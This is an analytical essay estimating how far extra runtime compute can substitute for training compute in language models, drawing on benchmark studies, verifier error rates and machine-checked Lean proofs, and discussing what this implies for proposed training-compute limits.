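In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared a small model that used extra runtime compute with a model about 14 times larger that gave a single answer. They tested both on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They fine-tuned the small model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, to revise its own answers, and separately trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. For each question, the system used the strategy that had worked best on other questions of similar difficulty.

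Both sides got the same total compute, counting training and runtime together. The larger model had M times as many parameters and the same amount of training data, so it used M times as much compute both for training and for each token it wrote. The small model could spend what it had saved on training on its answers. That allowed it

M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

times the compute of one of its ordinary answers, where R is the number of tokens generated at runtime divided by the number of training tokens. The 3 comes from the 6N FLOP per token for training and 2N for running the model. With M at 14, the formula gives the highest r at which the small model can still match the larger one:

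| Runtime tokens per training token (R) | Small model's budget, in ordinary answers | Budget relative to the larger model's answer | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

A heavier workload leaves r unchanged but lowers the highest r at which the small model still uses less total compute, because the compute saved in training is spread over more answers.

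Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, extra runtime compute generally beat the larger model even at the heaviest workload, which puts r below 0.05. On questions of medium difficulty, it usually did better than the larger model at the lightest workload and worse at the heaviest, so r was between 0.05 and 1.1. On the hardest questions, extra runtime compute helped very little and the larger model was generally the better use of the budget, so r was above 1.1 and may not have been finite.

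These bounds depend on the method. Matching the strategy to each question's difficulty did as well as picking the best of many samples, with up to four times less compute. A fourfold saving is 0.6 OOMs, enough to lower r by about 0.5 in this comparison. The compute count leaves out the compute for estimating each question's difficulty, and the larger model got no extra runtime compute. The larger model was also not the best that could be trained with its compute, since its developers would normally have increased the training data along with the parameters. These last three factors make r look lower than it should.

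Roberts and colleagues held the training and runtime budgets fixed and varied only model size, across 106 models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Small, heavily overtrained models scored highest on all eight tasks. On one task, predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with 27 samples scored 49.9%, against 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with about two samples. These scores measure coverage, so they assume a verifier that can pick out a correct sample. Still, a study that shrinks a model without giving it more data will miss some of the best small models, and its estimate of r will be too high.

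### What o1 added

Snell and colleagues had to add methods for revising and checking answers because their model was bad at both. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that had learned to revise and check its answers within a single long chain of thought. o1's accuracy on AIME rose with more reinforcement learning and with more runtime compute. Ord used the chart of these results to derive an r of about 0.5 for reinforcement learning alone.

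The tables in the announcement show that the gain from drawing more samples depends on the task. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% by majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science questions, majority vote over 64 samples raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%, but on the biology questions it lowered the score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

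Using 1.8 OOMs more runtime compute added about 9 points on AIME and less than 1 on GPQA Diamond. If ten times more training compute would have added 10 points on both tests, r would have been about 2 on AIME and about 26 on GPQA Diamond, for the same model and the same way of using runtime compute. Longer reasoning might have improved the GPQA Diamond score more than voting did, but the announcement doesn't separate the two on that test.

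### Science questions across training budgets

Ruiloba Portilla, writing for a fellowship at MIRI, an AI safety organisation, estimated an exchange rate from published scores. In the GPQA Diamond comparison from the first section, the two models differed tenfold in training compute and used 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens. This gives an r of about 1.2 when runtime compute is measured in tokens.

The data behind this figure are imprecise. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands of training compute half an OOM wide, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and interpolated to find where the average crossed 70%. Two models in bands that start 1 OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs of training compute, so r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. When compute is measured in FLOP, the central figure falls to perhaps 0.7.

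The token counts are totals for a full run of the benchmark's 198 questions. If each question ran once, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question, which leaves little room for extended reasoning, and the others used about 8,000. The comparison is therefore probably between large models that answered almost directly and smaller models that had learned to reason at length. If so, some of the apparent tradeoff between training and runtime compute comes from a difference in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

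On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens than those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. That makes r about 1, again measured in tokens.

A better-controlled comparison uses OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released on the same day. The larger model took 9 times as much training compute but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so token counts are a fair proxy for runtime FLOP. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

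The data suggest that on harder, longer tasks, training and runtime compute work together more than they replace each other. Larger models gain more per token on these tasks, so giving both a larger and a smaller model more tokens widens the gap between them. Ruiloba Portilla at one point draws the opposite conclusion from the same pattern, that runtime compute replaces training best on such tasks.

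### Model size against reasoning length

In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with different limits on reasoning length. On the 2024 AIME, reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens helped only the models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

More surprisingly, the best model size depended on which resources they counted. When they counted only FLOP, every model size was the best choice at some level of accuracy, but when they also counted the time chips spend moving data, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones given the same resources, even at scores below 40%.

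The reason is the KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that the chip reads again for each new token. The cache shrinks much less than the model does. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large. On average, doubling the parameters made the cache 1.18 times larger.

A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same data, might need ten times as many tokens per answer. By the rule of 2N FLOP per token, its answers would take the same compute as the larger model's, so r would be 0. But if reading the cache dominates, chip time grows with the square of the answer's length. The longer answers then multiply chip time by 100, and the model's smaller size reduces it by a factor of only 1.7. Each answer takes nearly 60 times as much chip time, and r is about 1.8. Estimates of r in FLOP are therefore too low for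 anyone who pays for chip time, especially when the small model has to reason at great length. Methods that read only part of the cache reduce the difference. The 14-billion threshold isn't general either, since it was 7 billion in another family of models.

Other results for Qwen models also suggest that small models stop benefiting from longer reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports runs of three Qwen3 models at similar reasoning lengths. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.6% on the 2024 AIME with about 13,000 tokens per answer, the 1.7-billion model 40.0% with 15,000, and the 0.6-billion model 13.3% with 16,000. By the paper's count, the 1.7-billion model used less than a fifth of the largest model's compute. But if models of that size gain nothing beyond 10,000 tokens, using the remaining compute for a longer chain of thought would not raise its score.

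*Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. Small models that reasoned at length did worse than larger models that gave short answers, and they were also slower. Longer reasoning could not make up for even a fourfold difference in size (0.6 OOMs). The small models also often failed to give their final answer in the required form after a long chain of reasoning, and needed a second pass to extract it.

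### Where more tokens stop helping

The point at which a model stops improving moves with the difficulty of the problems. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran gpt-oss-20b at its three settings for reasoning effort and got these scores:

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
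| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

The model's arithmetic score has already levelled off at low effort, while its AIME score is still rising quickly at high effort. Scores on the easier tests level off near 95%, mostly because there are no harder questions left to solve. GPQA Diamond is more informative because gains nearly stop at about 70%, with many questions still unsolved.

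Generating more tokens can also raise a model's score on a hard task without closing the gap to its score on an easier one. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models on finding a sequence of words in a long text. GPT-5.4 improved steadily as it wrote more tokens, but its scores on the harder variants never reached its score on the basic version. When models failed, they got even the first word wrong, which suggests that they had never located the sequence.

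Tasks that are easy for a conventional program can be hard for a language model. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five open models write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning on twelve algorithmic tasks, then cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for an answer. Sorting a list of 80 numbers, which is quick for a computer, took one model more tokens to reach 50% accuracy than subset sum, for which nobody expects a generally fast algorithm. A sorted list is a long output, which gives the model more chances to make an error. The models largely agreed on which tasks needed the most tokens, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. A forecaster could therefore estimate how accuracy on a task varies with reasoning length for one model and expect the task to rank similarly in difficulty for others, but shouldn't expect them to reach the same maximum accuracy.

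How long a model keeps improving as its token limit rises can depend more on post-training than on size. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes runs that generated 5,000 solutions to each problem from an international programming olympiad, with different limits on solution length. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. Both gpt-oss models were behind it at shorter lengths, but they kept improving up to their limits and overtook it. An r measured at 10,000 tokens per solution would have had the wrong sign at the longest lengths.

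On some tasks, adding runtime compute beyond a certain point lowers accuracy, so it can't substitute for more training compute. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that heavier reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on complex questions about what people in a story believe. On one such benchmark, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and a model with 32 billion parameters did best with a limit of 2,000.

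Ruiloba Portilla found that among the models released in each half-year, scores levelled off at some number of tokens. In most periods, the models that used the most tokens did not score highest. But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next, so a ceiling measured on one year's models will probably be too low for the next year's.

### Effort settings on current models

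Frontier developers now offer runtime compute as a setting, which makes the local slope of performance against runtime compute easy to see. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in which raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, for about 2.5 times the output tokens. That is a rate of about 23 points per tenfold increase in tokens. For r to reach 1, a tenfold increase in training compute would also have to add about 23 points.

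In other measurements, accuracy barely rises with a larger reasoning budget. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Increasing the budget eightfold then added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. The budget was hardly a constraint, though, since the models used only 7% to 20% of it at the medium setting.

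*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that two Qwen3 models reasoned for about as long as the problem seemed to need, regardless of the token budget written into the prompt. A request for 256 tokens produced 433. Accuracy stayed flat across budgets, but runtime compute had hardly changed, so the result isn't evidence that accuracy had reached a ceiling.

The range users can reach this way is also narrow. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at every effort level in September, the cost per task ranged from $0.82 at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest, or 0.6 OOMs. Published scores at different effort levels can show the slope only around the operating point, not the effect of a hundred or a thousand times more runtime compute.

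For agents, which act in many steps, higher reasoning effort can even reduce total runtime compute. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort for about $38,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. Reasoning more at each step cost less overall, probably because the model wasted fewer steps.

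The software around the model mattered more than the effort setting. With a version that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, even with reasoning switched off, and the runs cost less. The training and effort settings were the same as in the first set of runs. An estimate of the model's maximum score based on those first runs would have been about 35 points too low.

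### Models differ in more than compute

Comparisons between separately developed models don't isolate the effect of trading training compute for runtime compute, because the models also differ in other ways. In results from Prucs and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025, while Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, nearly seven times its size, scored 26.7%. The version of Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning scored 50.0%, so nearly half of the 50-point gap has other causes, probably better data and post-training.

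*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 3-billion model beat it on both MATH-500 and AIME while running more efficiently. Taken literally, this means the 3-billion model used less compute for both training and runtime, so r was negative. That can happen on very easy problems, but on AIME the smaller model more likely benefited from a better recipe, which would put the two models on different equal-performance curves. The results also depended heavily on the verifier, whose training compute should be counted too.

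Distillation also hides training compute. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the small models that Prucs and colleagues tested, learned from the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1. Counting only its own training FLOP leaves out most of the compute that produced its ability. When such models are at the low end of the training axis, r appears lower than it is.

The largest models have also come to need fewer tokens over time to reach the same capability. GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's overall index using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1. The difference could come from a larger training run or from post-training that taught Astra to reason more concisely.

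Even within one model, comparing accuracy across reasoning lengths can mislead. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so a plot of accuracy against length across questions will slope downward even if longer reasoning helps on each question. Researchers can avoid this problem by cutting the same chain of reasoning off at different points, as Wu and colleagues did, or by setting limits in advance, as in *Kinetics*.

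### The exchange rates side by side

The table collects the results that convert to r, with two estimates from earlier sections for comparison. Training saved is in OOMs.

| Comparison | Training saved | Runtime compute added (OOMs) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, easy questions | 1.15 | Under 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| Snell and colleagues, medium questions | 1.15 | 0.05 to 1.3 | 0.05 to 1.1 |
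| Snell and colleagues, hardest questions | 1.15 | Over 1.3 | Above 1.1, perhaps no finite value |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | About 1 | 1.16 | 1.2 (0.8 to 2.3) |
| The same, roughly converted to FLOP | About 1 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, long documents, in tokens | About 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, 2 billion parameters for 8 billion | 0.6, if the data were equal | Longer reasoning was not enough | No finite value found |
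| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Ord, o1 and o3 | 1, reinforcement learning only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Where runtime compute can replace training compute at all, most central estimates of the exchange rate lie between 0.5 and 1.5, a range that includes the 1.2 Jones measured in Hex. GATE's default rate of 2 therefore somewhat overstates the runtime compute needed. But GATE also greatly overstates how much training compute can be saved, since it allows 2.5 OOMs on every task and none of these comparisons saves more than about 1.15.

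An average over tasks would also be misleading in a model of takeoff, because a mixture of tasks with r near zero and tasks with no finite r doesn't behave like a set of tasks that all have an r of 1. Runtime compute would automate the first group almost at once, but automating the second would still require a larger training run.

### What this means for training-compute thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla set out to test a proposal from MIRI's Technical Governance Team for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²². These limits work only if a model trained with little compute has limited abilities however long people run it.

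Ord has raised the possibility that extra runtime compute could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At an r of 1.2, that would take 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,000 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla considers this unlikely, because in the published scores the curves flatten before that point and models with more training do better at any token budget. The evidence supports this view for a single long answer. The evidence also means that a limit on training compute needs a margin. If runtime compute can replace 1 OOM of training, a rule meant to prevent the abilities of an ordinary 10²⁵-FLOP model has to set its limit at about 10²⁴ FLOP.

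A margin of one order of magnitude may be too small. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from 10 times more training compute. Early reinforcement learning for reasoning used little compute. At 1% of a 10²⁴-FLOP run, it would take 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the proposed limit on post-training. A developer could therefore stay within both limits and still produce a model that uses runtime compute far better than the older models in the data.

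Ruiloba Portilla's data also cover only single runs of each benchmark, mostly on science and mathematics, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. The data leave out systems that sample thousands of answers and filter them. In the 2023 estimates, that method could trade runtime compute for training compute over the widest range, provided that correct answers could be reliably recognised.

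## Whether the exchange depends on cheap checking of answers

In most measurements on language models, runtime compute replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute at best. For tasks with easily checked answers, Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that six orders of magnitude more runtime compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. On such tasks, a developer can generate thousands of answers and keep a correct one. If the developer can't tell which answers are correct, generating more of them helps very little.

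### Coverage on one problem and on many

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the coverage formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, coverage is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. Coverage is below 100% after 100 attempts because some batches of 100 contain several correct answers and others contain none.

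Coverage of a whole benchmark rises much more slowly, because the problems differ in difficulty. Take a benchmark with equal numbers of problems that a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time:

| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
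| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points, mostly by bringing the next group of problems within reach.

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to pˢ, the unsolved share follows a power law, falling in proportion to k⁻ˢ. With s at 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the number of unsolved problems.

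In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found this kind of slow rise in real models when they drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. (This is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown of the poker programs.) They fitted coverage c with log c ≈ akᵇ, where k is the number of answers per problem and a and b are negative. Near full coverage, log c is about −(1 − c), so the formula becomes a power law for the unsolved share. The formula fit most tasks well but fit formal proofs noticeably worse.

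Their curves also bear on the exchange rate r. With attempts on a logarithmic axis, models from the same family had coverage curves of nearly the same shape, with a weaker model's curve further to the right. The weaker model therefore needed about the same multiple of the stronger model's attempts at every level of coverage, which would make r constant, with no ceiling. But this applies only if the user can recognise every correct answer and the weaker model sometimes succeeds. All eight models in one family, Pythia, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

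### What a verifier's mistakes do

Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Among accepted answers, the share that is correct is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts, k, doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer any more likely to be right. With p at 1% and f at 5%, only 17% of accepted answers are correct. A stronger model that is right 30% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate even without a verifier, however many answers the weaker model writes.

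The table gives the accuracy of accepted answers for several values of p. If p fell tenfold for each OOM cut from training compute, which is a made-up rate, each row would represent 1 OOM less training compute than the row above.

| p | Average attempts per correct answer | Accuracy if f = 0 | Accuracy if f = 0.1% | Accuracy if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 91% | 17% |
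| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100% | 9% | 0.2% |

A developer who needs 90% accuracy can save 1 OOM of training compute if f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, is 0.1%. If f is 5%, even the model in the top row isn't accurate enough. If f is zero, only the price of runtime compute limits the saving. The exchange range for repeated sampling therefore depends mainly on f, which has to fall about as fast as p does to maintain accuracy.

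Developers can use some of their runtime compute to reduce f. If they accept only answers that pass two checks, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, a false-positive rate of 5% falls to 0.25%. But the mistakes are often not independent. If no test in a test suite uses an empty list, a program that crashes only on empty lists will pass every time.

### Learned verifiers and voting

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built an early learned verifier for language models. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of thousands of grade-school math problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. On each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the second model scored highest. This improved performance about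 as much as making the model 30 times larger, a result Davidson cites.

The two models in the study have 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, also a ratio of about 30, which allows a rough estimate of r. Writing and scoring 100 solutions takes about 200 passes through the small model, or 7 times the compute the large model uses for one answer. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the small model took about a thirtieth of the large model's training compute. About 0.8 OOMs of runtime compute therefore replaced 1.5 OOMs of training compute, so r was roughly 0.6, leaving out the compute for training the verifier.

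With the 6-billion-parameter model, the score rose as the system wrote more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates very highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, so the verifier may have been relying on fairly crude signs of a bad solution.

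Brown and colleagues later showed that extra runtime compute can add little accuracy when the verifier is weak. They sampled Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority voting or a learned scoring model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy from this hundredfold increase was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, because wrong answers will outnumber it.

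Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the same model reached the right answer to grade-school problems. They found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select.

### Test suites for software

Software developers often already have a test suite that can serve as a verifier. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, whereas GPT-4o fixed 24% with one attempt for $39.

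The 56% overstates what a developer could achieve in practice. The benchmark's tests come from the same code changes that fixed the bugs, so a developer with a new bug report wouldn't have them. The tests were also sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the bugs, the test suite gave inconsistent results on the same program, and in a separate set of contest problems, 35 of 122 test suites rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

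Rejecting a correct program only wastes an attempt, but accepting a wrong one limits accuracy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of short programming exercises, each with a small test suite and a much more thorough one. They used the small suite as the verifier and the thorough one to check whether accepted programs were correct. A larger share of the accepted programs were wrong for weaker models, as the formula predicts when p is lower. Some models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, no matter how many samples they drew.

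The share of wrong programs among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't include k because it describes a single task, whereas a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with f at 5%. After one attempt per task, the verifier has accepted a program for 48% of the tasks, and 94% of those programs are right. After unlimited attempts, it has accepted one for every task, but only 58% are right, because most of the additional programs are for the hard tasks and most of them are wrong.

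Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they analysed, even though they counted runtime compute as free. For some models the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, and these models could make far more attempts when the penalty was smaller. The exercises were simple and the tests were fixed, whereas a developer can write more tests when wrong programs pass.

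### When another model is the judge

Most written work can't be checked with a test suite, so developers often ask a second model to judge it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) works out when drawing more samples for such a judge should help more than adding training data. The paper analyses a linear regression trained on n noisy examples, which is a much simpler system than a language model. The regression draws k predictions at random around its best estimate, and a judge scores each one by how close it is to the judge's own estimate of the right value.

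If a judge always picks the best of k predictions, the error is proportional to 1/k². The nearest of k random points is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k from the truth, and the error is the square of that distance. Taking ten times more samples therefore reduces the error a hundredfold, while ten times more training data changes it very little if the system already has plenty. Sampling's advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, which in this model means noisier data.

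If the judge is too far off, the error falls at first and then rises as the number of samples, k, grows. Sometimes returning a prediction with a lower score reduces the damage from a poor judge. Halder and Pehlevan saw similar behaviour in small language models on grade-school mathematics. The error was lowest at an intermediate k with a weak judge, but kept falling almost steadily with a judge that checked each step of the reasoning. They describe this agreement as only qualitative. Their analysis compares equal percentage increases in samples and data, not equal amounts of compute, and gives no value for r.

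On hard mathematics, model judges have tended to accept too many errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested them on individual steps of solutions to olympiad-level problems and found that some accepted the great majority of steps, right or wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the judge accepted the step. When f is close to 1, the judge barely raises the accuracy of accepted answers above p.

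### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier with no false positives. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write a theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, or about 200,000 tokens for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof. Checking the proof took far less work. A full rebuild of all 13 million lines takes just under 6 hours on 96 processor cores, according to the companion report, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

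The project resembles the invented 100-step task from the discussion of Davidson's model, in which checking each step made a weak model's errors almost harmless. The project had nearly 30,000 steps, and the agents could build on a theorem as soon as Lean accepted its proof. Lean couldn't check whether a theorem was worth proving, so the agents reviewed one another's proposed statements, sometimes wrongly. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before any agent tried to prove it. A false statement that passed review would have wasted work but would not have made the final proof wrong, because no agent could have completed a valid proof of it.

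This evidence doesn't give an exchange rate between training and runtime compute, because Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute, or reported how a weaker model would have done on the same task. The agents were also following a known proof, and formalising an argument may need much less ability than discovering one.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison by giving different models the same simple system for writing Lean proofs and recording the cost. One of their benchmarks has 100 research conjectures with known solutions, and another has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

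| Benchmark | Model | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved conjectures | DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| Solved conjectures | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Solved conjectures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Solved conjectures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| Solved conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| Algebra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $14.35 | 43 |
| Algebra | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $113 | 81 |
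| Algebra | GPT-5.6 Sol | $38 | 90 |

On the conjectures, the cheap DeepSeek model came within two problems of a far more expensive one. On the algebra problems, it solved fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a smaller budget, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol even at three times the cost. So models aren't interchangeable even when checking is near-perfect. We can't calculate r from these figures because they are in dollars at the sellers' prices and the training compute isn't given.

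The same experiments suggest that a checker can help a model repair its proofs as well as filter finished answers. A simple rival method using DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5% of a set of 200 university competition problems, with 32 separate attempts per problem. The system of Moalla and colleagues, using the same model, solved 89.0% of the full set of 672 with one long attempt per problem, in which the model read Lean's error messages and repaired its proof. The two methods differ in other ways too, but a model that can use error messages to fix a proof has an obvious advantage over one that starts again.

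### What a proof checker leaves open

Automatic checking doesn't help when the model never produces a correct proof. Moalla and colleagues also tried 236 targets listed as open and settled eight of them. In several other cases, the system disproved a statement only because its Lean version was wrong. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have already proved, but the Lean version was missing a hypothesis. Lean guarantees that a proof matches the written statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

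Proof checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that let the security firm pass off a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. In an extreme case, two of Lean's ways of evaluating a piece of text gave different results, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel itself was sound, and a list of the proof's assumptions would have exposed the trick. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted it. Still, a system that tries millions of proofs will eventually find such bugs if they exist, so a proof checker's tiny f matters more as k grows.

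Checking a Lean proof takes very little compute, but writing the proof in Lean can take much more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to derive that theorem from first principles because Lean's library lacked it.

Published costs for new mathematics are harder to interpret. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI announced results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's cost figure as under $2,000 per problem, although other readers took it as the total for all ten. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. Without data on the failures, nobody can calculate p or the average cost of a success. Epoch AI avoids this problem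 in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the set of problems in advance and reporting every result.

### Long reasoning without an outside check

Most people who use extra runtime compute today let a model reason for longer, without a proof checker. This works on many tasks, as the AIME scores of o1 and gpt-oss-20b showed. Neither model received feedback during the test on whether its answers were right, so the exchange can't depend entirely on an external verifier.

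Such a model still has to detect its own mistakes. If it approves a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, then by the earlier formula its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. Take a model that is right 20% of the time and approves 90% of its correct answers. If it approves 10% of its wrong answers, 69% of the approved answers are correct. If it approves 60% of them, only 27% are correct. Further checks help only to the extent that they catch mistakes the earlier checks missed.

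Developers can train a model to check its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training only this skill improved the model's answers about as much as training it to produce them, and with much shorter reasoning. When the model then generated several solutions and scored each one without an outside verifier, its results on mathematics benchmarks improved further.

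In such cases, much of the checking happens during training. Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell which attempts to reward, and in mathematics and programming that is usually a known answer or a test. A model trained this way can use runtime compute without a verifier because its developer used one during training. Success on competition mathematics is weak evidence of how well the skill carries over to work that nobody could score in training.

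The exchange may be limited for factual questions, as Noam Brown's example of the capital of Bhutan suggests. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers to general-knowledge questions than at producing them. The paper attributes this result to the kind of facts tested and argues that, for other kinds of facts, models are better at checking answers than at producing them. It also cites cases in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

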